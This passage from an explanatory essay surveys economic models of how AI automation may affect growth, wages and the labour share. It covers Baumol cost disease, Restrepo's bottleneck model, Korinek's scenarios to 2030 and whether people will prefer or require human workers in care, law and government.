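In a competitive economy, each group's part of this sum equals its share of spending, so the R term makes up 1−s of the total. When F becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and the sum shrinks to 1−s of its old value. Because the exponent is negative, a smaller sum means more output, and output rises by the factor

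(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this version, which holds R fixed, as if the people who did the freed tasks stopped working. Baumol's workers moved to the other sector instead. If the displaced workers and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, R itself grows by the factor 1/(1−s). Multiplying the two gives the full gain:

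(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti consider two cases, one in which AI makes software free and one in which it makes cognitive work free. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, assuming that two-thirds of GDP goes to labour and half of that pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer. The table shows how much output rises in each case.

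| Elasticity σ | Software, displaced workers idle | Software, displaced workers move | Cognitive work, displaced workers idle | Cognitive work, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

With an elasticity of zero, tasks cannot substitute for one another, so the whole gain comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), which is 1.5 for cognitive work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the factor for cognitive work is 2.25. Making software free changes output little in any row, but making cognitive work free could add nothing or multiply output by five.

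Jones's figures do not all fit the same elasticity. His study with Tonetti assumes 0.3 and leaves displaced workers idle, which gives the 19 per cent for cognitive work (the published figure is 18). In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calculates that GDP would rise by only 19 per cent if AI replaced half of all economic inputs, according to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That figure fits an elasticity of 0.2 with displaced workers idle. If they moved to other work, output would rise by 138 per cent at the same elasticity. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Jones said that infinite software would make Americans just 2 per cent richer, which matches an elasticity of 0.5 with displaced workers idle.

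These numbers are therefore small as much because of the assumption that laid-off workers stay idle as because of the weak links. That assumption may be realistic for a year or two, since a laid-off programmer cannot become an electrician at once. It is unrealistic over decades, and Jones and Tonetti drop it when they analyze history and long-run growth.

The formula with moving workers also overstates the gains because it assumes that workers who move to the remaining tasks have as much equipment as the people already there. Suppose all the cognitive workers take up manual work but nobody builds more machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles instead of rising by 125 per cent, and the average wage does not rise. Labour has become plentiful relative to machines, so the owners of machines collect the entire gain. Wages rise only as investors build more machines.

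Computers provide some of the evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. The chips in a modern computer have about 50 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share should have risen. Jones and Tonetti also cite a survey of earlier research that found an average elasticity of about 0.3 between capital and labour, though more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because part of the substitution economists observe comes from machines taking over new tasks.

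### How automation produced past growth

Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain the past. Economists call the growth that extra workers and extra machines cannot explain total factor productivity, or TFP. In American private business it grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. The model divides it into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus remaining gains such as improvements in the quality of goods. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

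To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth of labour's effective productivity, 2.3 per cent a year, and subtract the contribution of crowding. When machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks that people still do, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and their effective productivity rises by 1/(1−σ) per cent, the same exponent as in the formula with moving workers. At an elasticity of 0.3 this is 1.43 per cent. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, so crowding contributed 1.43 × 1.7, or about 2.4 per cent a year. That is slightly more than all of the growth, so the baseline is −0.1 per cent a year.

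Nearly all TFP growth must then have come from the gap. Capital's average share of income was 0.35, so the gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti also examined five industries, from farming to software, where the gap was between 3.2 and 9.5 points, with computers the highest. The figures already exclude gains from more schooling, so the claim that people have hardly improved since 1950 is less implausible than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

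The estimated rate of automation is the weakest part of the study. No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines did each one. By these estimates, the automated share of private-business tasks was about a third in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the smallest gap consistent with the data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business, and below zero in software. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and warned that the automation estimates were the study's weak link.

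Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Nearly all income would have gone to workers, but the economy would hardly have grown. Capital's actual share was 42 per cent in 2023. It held up because machines took over new tasks about as fast as cost disease reduced the share of income from the old ones. A stable labour share in the past therefore does not show that human tasks were safe from automation.

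### The simulated path

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti model a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including the research that produces new ideas. They run the model at two speeds.

In the slow version, machine productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, as it has in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person starts at 2 per cent a year and reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

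In the fast version, machines improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This is a sign that the model has stopped applying, but it shows how strong the feedback becomes. In newer runs that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast version reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Both versions start around 2020, and American growth since then has averaged well below the fast version's rate.

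Growth eventually explodes if the strength of the feedback, roughly (0.5 + 1.43x)/3, is above one. Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. The strength is about 2 in the fast version and just under 1 in the slow one. The slow version is close to the boundary, because raising its automation rate from 1.7 to 2 per cent a year would increase the strength to 1.12, although the explosion would then take a very long time.

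Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks machines can eventually do. If 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever, workers eventually receive all income, and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The economy, in their words, "ultimately succumbs to the Baumol cost disease". If machines can eventually do everything, capital takes all income and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, some human tasks always remain but shrink toward nothing, and capital's share of income settles near 37 per cent.

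In the slow version, growth and income per person follow almost the same path for 75 years whichever ending follows, so nobody could tell from GDP figures over that period whether human work would end up worth everything or nothing. Which ending follows is also an assumption. As examples of tasks that may need people for decades, Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. They chose these examples by judgement, and nothing in the data since 1950 identifies them.

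### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models wages and jobs over a much shorter period. The September 2026 paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, and Charles Jones is one of its five authors. It uses a task model with an elasticity of 0.5 and divides workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations, which include managerial, professional, sales and office jobs and make up about 62 per cent of employment. The second works in all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations.

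The three scenarios have no assigned probabilities. They differ mainly in how much work AI can affect by 2030, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
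| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. When the median expectations of AI from the paper's survey of 10,980 American adults were put into the model, the results came close to the substantial scenario.

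Workers move as they do in Baumol's model, with electricians in the stagnant sector. Demand for electricians' work grows with the economy, and its rising cost reduces demand only a little because the elasticity is below one. Since the number of workers is fixed, the extra jobs have to be filled by people from cognitive occupations. With the extreme scenario's settings, the model's equations imply that if everyone could change jobs freely, there would be about 39 per cent more workers in the other occupations and about 23 per cent fewer in cognitive ones.

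The model makes it hard for former office workers to find jobs in the other group, and hardest in the extreme scenario. They cannot make this move by 2030, which accounts for much of the difference in wages. Employers compete for too few electricians, while unemployed office workers hold down pay for cognitive work. In the long run the model has a single wage, as Baumol's did, so the 34 per cent is largely a temporary premium for workers in the group with the labour shortage.

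In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45 per cent of it instead of 60, so their total pay is about 1 per cent lower. Essentially all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Workers and spending move toward the tasks that AI does not do, as cost disease predicts, but this does not raise total pay.

Part of the reason is that capital takes time to build. When AI automates a task, the whole wage bill for that task passes to the owners of machines, but only the cost saving makes the economy richer. In the substantial scenario, the average wage in 2030 would be 5.5 per cent above its path without AI if capital could expand freely. With the model's slower expansion, it would be 1.9 per cent above, and if capital expanded slowly enough, wages would fall. AI Frontiers' case for vastly cheaper machines also holds in this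 model, but only if the machines are plentiful as well as cheap.

Care, law and government also include workers from both groups. The paper classes doctors, nurses, teachers, social workers, lawyers and judges as cognitive, along with most office staff in public agencies. It puts care assistants, police and prison officers in the other group. Care assistants are therefore in the group that gains 34 per cent and nurses in the group that loses 11.5 per cent, although the paper acknowledges that exposure varies widely within each group. A forecast that health care will employ more people is thus little guide to which of its workers will gain.

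Workers can still move into the other occupations because Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is also largely why they stop at 2030. Their result shows what happens if AI can do office work several years before robots can do physical work such as rewiring houses, but it can't be used to estimate how long that gap will last.

### Whether the assumed pace is too slow

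Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of Jones's reasoning but expects faster growth, of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, which is more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest run. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's five examples growth depends on. He thinks AI became general enough about a decade ago for learning in one task to carry over to others, and that the data Jones uses, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. He also thinks robots now need only ordinary engineering, more data and more computing power, not new scientific insight.

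For cognitive work, the measurements support his view. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. If the November pace held, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

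There is no simple way to convert a time horizon into the rate at which machines take over tasks across an economy, but the two can be compared. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in about 27 per cent of all work by the start of 2030, nearly all of it after mid-2026. That is 8 or 9 per cent of the remaining human work each year, against 1.7 per cent in private business since 1950 and about 4 per cent in the computer industry. McCluskey's forecast requires a pace at least as fast, including in physical work. METR's figures make such a pace believable for programming but provide almost no evidence about physical work such as plumbing.

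The economists reply that a technology can become far more capable without speeding up growth to match. Jones and Taylor both point out that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper over half a century, while American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. Jones suggests that great inventions such as electricity and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next of them. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot races that launched them. Taylor adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments take time to adapt.

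Current usage figures support the reply, at least for now. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios in mid-2026, with AI affecting about 14 per cent of work and people using it for about a tenth of that, or roughly 1.4 per cent of all work. Use could still catch up with capability quickly, and the economists' own position allows for this. Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because someone who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

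In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the structure of the model, noting that nothing in it would have surprised a growth economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas a real company would aim its research at whichever bottleneck was costing it the most. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up their own development. Finally, it leaves out digital workers, which are copies of an AI system that a firm could add as fast as it could buy computers. These would remove the main drag on growth, the slowly growing supply of human labour.

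The objection that matters most for lasting human roles is that firms can direct research toward automating them. Cost disease makes the remaining human tasks more expensive, so firms can earn more by automating them. As a carer's pay rises, for example, so does the reward for inventing a machine to replace the carer. Jones and Tonetti concede that research effort would presumably shift toward these tasks, though their model does not include this.

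Their model does let machines speed up research, and so does the one by Korinek and colleagues. In the latter, even the extreme scenario leaves the stock of ideas in 2030 only 0.6 per cent higher than without AI, because physical tasks still limit research and new ideas take decades to build up. But Korinek and colleagues assume AI's own improvement in each scenario, and they call their estimate of the research effect a lower bound. Modelling research this way answers Coey's criticism only in part, though Coey admits that it is far easier to list what a model lacks than to build a better one.

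McCluskey replies to the weak-link argument that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He still expects bottlenecks after 2030, but in things like energy supply. He allows that something might still prevent the automation of dementia care or sport, but says that growth does not depend on them. The task model assumes that every task is essential, so a shortage of night carers would limit the output of steel. Without that assumption, factories, mines and laboratories could expand with hardly any people in them while nurses still cared for patients. Human care would last and become very expensive relative to steel, but it would be a bottleneck only for care itself.

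## Growth models in which machines take over the bottleneck

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model that separates the work an economy needs in order to grow from the work it could keep growing without. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, drops the assumption that some essential tasks always need a person, which protects workers in weak-link models. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, arrives and that the world's stock of compute grows without limit.

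Compute in this model can include the energy and machinery that AI controls, so the model covers physical work such as lifting a patient as well as cognitive work such as reading a scan. Restrepo argues that enough compute can also make up for a machine's lack of human warmth, for instance by giving each therapy patient a team of experts available at any hour. On this view, a job that relies on the human touch takes more compute to automate, but automating it is never impossible. Whether anyone automates it depends on what else the compute could be used for.

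### Bottleneck and accessory work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck when output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, does too. All other work is accessory, meaning that output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of an extra hour of it stays bounded. Restrepo's July 2025 draft uses the term "accessory", which the October version changes to "supplementary".

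Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, scientific research, logistics, decision making, national defence and policing. His examples of accessory work include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. Neither list mentions health care or teaching. Restrepo offers the lists only as illustrations, because the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want in the future.

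### How machines reach the last bottleneck

The clinic's output of treatments is again 1/(1/tests + 1/consultations). Machines do all the tests, using one unit of compute per test, and ten doctors do one consultation each. In this version, a machine can also do an equally good consultation, using 100 units of compute. The table shows what happens as the clinic gets more compute and always uses it where it adds the most output.

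| Compute | Treatments | Consultations by machines | Pay per doctor, in treatments | Consultations' share of spending | Doctors' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 8 | 0.83 | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91 | 90 | 0.83 | 91% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 835 | 908 | 0.83 | 91% | 1% |

The first two rows show ordinary cost disease, and doctors' pay more than triples. At 100 units of compute, an extra consultation is worth exactly 100 times as much as an extra test, so using machines for consultations becomes worthwhile too. From then on the relative price stays at 100 to 1, so Baumol's first proposition, that the relative cost of the stagnant product rises without limit, no longer holds.

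The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck. If only a fixed number of people did some essential work, the value of one more hour of it would grow without limit and eventually exceed the finite value of the compute needed to supply that hour. Accessory work can remain with people because the value of an extra hour never rises that high.

Once machines work on every bottleneck, people and compute no longer make each other more valuable. The clinic's output becomes (compute + 100 × doctors)/121, so ten doctors contribute as much as 1,000 units of compute, and adding compute doesn't raise their pay.

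### The wage ceiling

If a machine provides an hour of service for m dollars and customers value it as much as an hour from a person, no one can earn more than m for that hour, because customers would choose the machine. If patients would pay h dollars extra for a human nurse, the nurse can earn up to m + h.

Suppose a nurse earns 40 dollars an hour, and the wage link raises that by 3 per cent a year. A machine whose work is valued equally costs 200 dollars an hour and gets 20 per cent cheaper each year. For about six years the machine costs more than the nurse and doesn't affect the nurse's pay, which rises to 48 dollars. After that, the machine's falling cost caps the nurse's pay, so by year ten nurses who stay in the job earn only 21 dollars an hour. If another job still pays more, nurses take it and machines do the nursing. But if the same machines have capped pay everywhere, changing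 jobs won't raise nurses' pay.

Restrepo measures the ceiling in compute. A worker earns the value of the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work they can do. People in accessory work that machines don't do earn less than that, since otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. So in his model judges may keep their jobs, but only because enough people already do the work to keep its value below the cost of the compute.

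Because total pay has a ceiling and compute can grow without limit, the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's present computing capacity at 10^21, so eight billion people together have between 8,000 and 8 million times today's computing capacity. If AGI already existed and compute doubled every year, his upper limit on the labour share would take between 13 and 23 years to fall to a half, and about seven more to fall below 1 per cent.

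### Higher average pay, but compared with what

Total wages in Restrepo's model are nevertheless at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce 1 per cent of the old output, which equals 1 per cent of the old wage bill because the old economy in this argument had no compute and all its output went to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which is 1 per cent of the new wage bill. No such move can raise total output in a competitive economy, so the new wage bill must be at least as large as the old one.

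This result is about the total, so a particular nurse or clerk may still lose. It also depends on the assumption that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and land income combined would still rise.

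In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that its baseline is an economy that had automated nothing. They find it unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation, and note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

### A growing sector with shrinking pay

In the clinic, consultations make up 91 per cent of spending in every row from the second onward, while the doctors' share of income falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent.

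The same can happen across a whole economy, since the share of all income that a sector's workers receive is the sector's share of spending times the share of its costs that goes to people (its human cost share). If stagnant sectors take 80 per cent of spending and have a human cost share of 70 per cent, their workers receive 56 per cent of all income. If the human cost share falls to 10 per cent, they receive 8 per cent. Growth of the sector cannot always make up for such a fall. Workers in a sector with 40 per cent of spending and a human cost share of 70 per cent receive 28 per cent of all income. Even if that sector grew to take all spending, its workers would receive a smaller share of income than before once the human cost share dropped below 28 per cent.

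Workers could still be better off in absolute terms, because 8 per cent of a much larger income may be worth more than 56 per cent of the old one. Total income would have to grow sevenfold for the same workforce to earn as much as before. That takes about 20 years at 10 per cent growth a year and almost a century at 2 per cent.

Thompson and colleagues argue that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, which Restrepo's model rules out by assuming constant returns to scale. They are probably right, but this shift in spending only raises the first number in the multiplication. It doesn't change the ceiling on pay, so the second number can still fall.

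### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of full automation with David Ricardo's theory of trade. A country that is worse at making everything still gains by specialising in whatever it is least bad at, and the same should hold for people trading with machines.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms, and a person can draft one contract or clean one room. In the time each takes to clean a room, the machine could draft 10 contracts and the person only one. The person should therefore clean, even though the machine is ten times better at it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that this holds as long as the machine's lead differs from task to task. It compares people with Italians, who earn more than they would if they were alone in the world.

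Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have tasks, but not that they will earn a living wage. The cleaner does a tenth of what the machine could do in an hour, and so can earn at most a tenth of the machine's hourly rent. If the machine rents for 200 dollars an hour, the cleaner can earn up to 20. If it rents for 5 dollars, the limit is 50 cents, even though the cleaner's comparative advantage has not changed. Pay therefore depends on how scarce machine time remains.

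The economics blogger Noah Smith makes this condition explicit in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He claims only that people might always have plentiful, well-paid jobs. One reason would be a limit on the total amount of AI that does not also limit people, such as a shortage of chips or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. Without such a limit, owners keep adding machines until an hour of machine time rents for little more than it costs to supply. Forethought's essay also allows that wages could fall to zero, for example because people and machines compete for other scarce resources.

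Restrepo adds that Ricardo never showed that both sides must specialise. When one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and only the small partner specialises. If machines are the large partner, they would clean rooms as well as draft contracts, and their costs would determine what a cleaned room is worth.

### Whether human tasks run out

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow wages along the way. They split jobs into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine would need. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then more complex ones. If the complexity of human tasks is bounded, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually perform them all. If it is unbounded, some tasks are always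 left for people. Korinek and Suh say the unbounded case can also stand for tasks that society decides never to hand over, such as some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers.

Their simulations start with people receiving 66 per cent of income and use an elasticity of 0.5.

| Scenario | Range of human tasks | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise for ever, with output growing about 2% a year |
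| Baseline AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many easy tasks and an endless tail of hard ones | Very fast, then slow | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages can collapse before machines can do every task, because they depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks and spreads machines over more. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour in comparable units, workers are no longer scarcer than machines and earn the same return. In one illustration with ten units of machinery per unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per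 cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

In both AGI scenarios, output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year while wages stay constant. By the model's equations, that final wage is about 64 per cent below the wage at the start of the simulation, and exactly what workers would earn in the same model if machines could do nothing. This pessimistic result is therefore compatible with Restrepo's optimistic one. Full automation leaves workers no worse off than they would be without automation, but possibly far worse off than they are today.

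Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay for now. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Wages could still fall later if automation pushes the labour share below that level.

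An endless supply of human tasks does not protect wages by itself either. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep rising only if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. That limit assumes that the economy eventually invests 56 per cent of its output. If it invested a quarter, which is closer to what rich countries do, the same equations would put the limit at 2.5 per cent. In American private business, machines have taken over an average of about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year since 1950, and the extreme scenario to 2030 implies 8 or 9 per cent. The model's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the margin could be small.

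Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If land or minerals earn 10 per cent of income and their supply cannot grow, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. If machines also take over research, faster technical progress can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but do not model them together.

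"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" also considers a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government has no reason to intervene until year 14. Its intervention then makes wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. A rule that keeps a job human would therefore have to stay in force while the lost output grew every year.

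### When office work goes first

The models so far rank tasks by a single measure of difficulty, but AI may be able to do most office work well before most physical work. Cost disease would then favour hands-on jobs for a while, as it does for electricians in the three scenarios to 2030. How long this lasts depends on how much more compute physical work needs than office work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that perception and movement, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than logic does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. In its example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years, and people keep half of all income in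 between.

The two dates mean little because the example has only half a million workers and treats the figure that Bara elsewhere gives for compute capacity per second as a year's supply. The 81-year gap between them is more informative because it depends only on the growth rate of compute and the ratio between the amounts of compute needed for physical work and office work. Bara's ranges for those amounts allow a ratio anywhere from a hundred to ten million. The table shows how many years would pass between the automation of office work and that of physical work.

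| Compute needed for physical work, relative to office work | Compute grows 22% a year | Compute doubles every year | Compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 | 7 | 3 |
| 10,000 times | 46 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 million times | 81 | 23 | 12 |

Korinek and Suh cite evidence that the compute used in leading AI systems doubled roughly every six months over a decade, though the world's total stock of compute need not grow as fast. Thompson and colleagues doubt that such rapid growth will last. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. The specialised chips that AI runs on kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for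 decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, better software could shrink the ratio, and Korinek and Suh expect the advances behind language models to reach non-routine manual work as well.

The period may also end gradually. Bara puts the labour share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17 per cent in that year, and the share doesn't fall below 1 per cent until around year 115. If some essential physical task could never be automated, people would keep their half of income permanently.

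Hands-on workers might not prosper in the meantime. In Bara's example their pay grows by about 10 per cent a year because the elasticity between the two kinds of work is one. But with an elasticity below one, as in the clinic example, they would receive a growing share of an economy that hardly grows. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* describes wages that rise while AI is new, then fall as displaced office workers move into physical jobs. High pay for physical work would strengthen the incentive to automate it.

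Restrepo expects the effect on pay when machines take over the bottleneck to depend on what was holding automation back. Pay levels off if compute was scarce, as it did for the doctors in the first table, but drops as soon as someone finds a working method if compute was plentiful and only the method was missing. Suppose the clinic had 10,000 units of compute before any machine could hold a consultation. Each doctor would earn the equivalent of 1.0 treatments. Once machines could hold consultations, output would jump from 10 treatments to 91, and a doctor's pay would fall to 0.83, or to 0.44 if a consultation took 4 units of compute instead of 100.

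## Work that people may want or require a person to do

In the clinic example, doctors' pay stops rising because patients accept a machine's consultation as the same product. But if patients are paying for twenty minutes with a doctor, a machine can offer something cheaper or more accurate, but not time with a doctor. This argument is the strongest way to repair the premise that machines cannot replace the people in care, law and government. The premise then depends on what buyers count as the service, so better machines do not weaken it.

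A preference or requirement for a person also restores cost disease in its purest form. Slow productivity growth in nursing or teaching may only reflect the machines available so far. But when a person's time is itself the product, an hour of work yields an hour of product by definition, and more compute can't change that. As the cost of using a machine instead falls toward zero, the ceiling on a nurse's wage comes to depend only on the extra that patients will pay for a person, which can rise with their incomes.

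Even a mild preference could be enough. Trammell gives an example in his Forethought essay, although he ends up doubting that human services will keep labour's share of income high. He writes a person's satisfaction as

10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. Hold L at 1 and let K grow. If prices reflect the satisfaction from one more unit, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, so those goods cost almost nothing. The example assumes that people go on wanting the human version and that nobody invents new machine-made goods to want.

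### Preferring a person and requiring one

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines outperformed people at every economically useful task. Besides tasks left to people by comparative advantage, he describes "preference limits", where people would rather have a person do the task, and "moral limits", where they think a person should. In both cases, people care about how the task is done as well as the result.

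Some preferences for human work are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a human being painted it. Others concern achievement, most clearly in chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov hoped that a person working with a computer would stay ahead of a computer alone. That did not happen, but by 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship, because people enjoy watching other people push their limits.

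Susskind's third kind of preference is for empathy, and he distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Machines have become good at understanding feelings, and some can tell a genuine expression of pain from a faked one better than people can, but he sees no progress towards machines that share them. A dying person may want company that shares their distress, which a machine that only recognises it could not provide. However, he thinks many professionals overestimate how much this preference protects their work. Many shoppers moved from friendly cashiers to automated checkouts, and many taxpayers from accountants to tax software, because they just wanted to pay for their goods or file a return.

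Moral limits matter more in law and government, where people rarely enjoy dealing with a judge or official but may feel entitled to a human decision. Some philosophers hold that a machine can only copy the human capacity for moral judgement, and others that only a person can bear responsibility for a decision. John Tasioulas adds an argument from solidarity, that a person who judges another shares the other's rational nature, while a machine does not.

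Susskind doubts that either kind of limit is secure. Few people would insist on a human process however much better the machine's results became. A patient who prefers a human doctor when both are equally accurate may choose the machine once it makes half as many mistakes. Tastes could even reverse if listeners came to marvel at music by a system that had learned from the whole record of human experience. A moral rule that gives any weight to results will stop requiring a person once the machine's results are good enough. A rule that concerns only the process can still require one, but Susskind expects its defenders to find it harder to ignore the results as they improve.

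Surveys suggest that most resistance to automation is of the weaker kind. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults for a study described in Harvard Business School's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of 940 occupations today, and for 58 per cent if AI were cheaper and better than a person, according to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* Only a narrow group of occupations stays off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant, according to teaching slides on the study from Victoria University of Wellington. People with moral objections hold them firmly, though. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change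 their minds. Respondents in both studies were judging imagined machines, and none had to pay for the human alternative.

### Jobs that outlasted their machines

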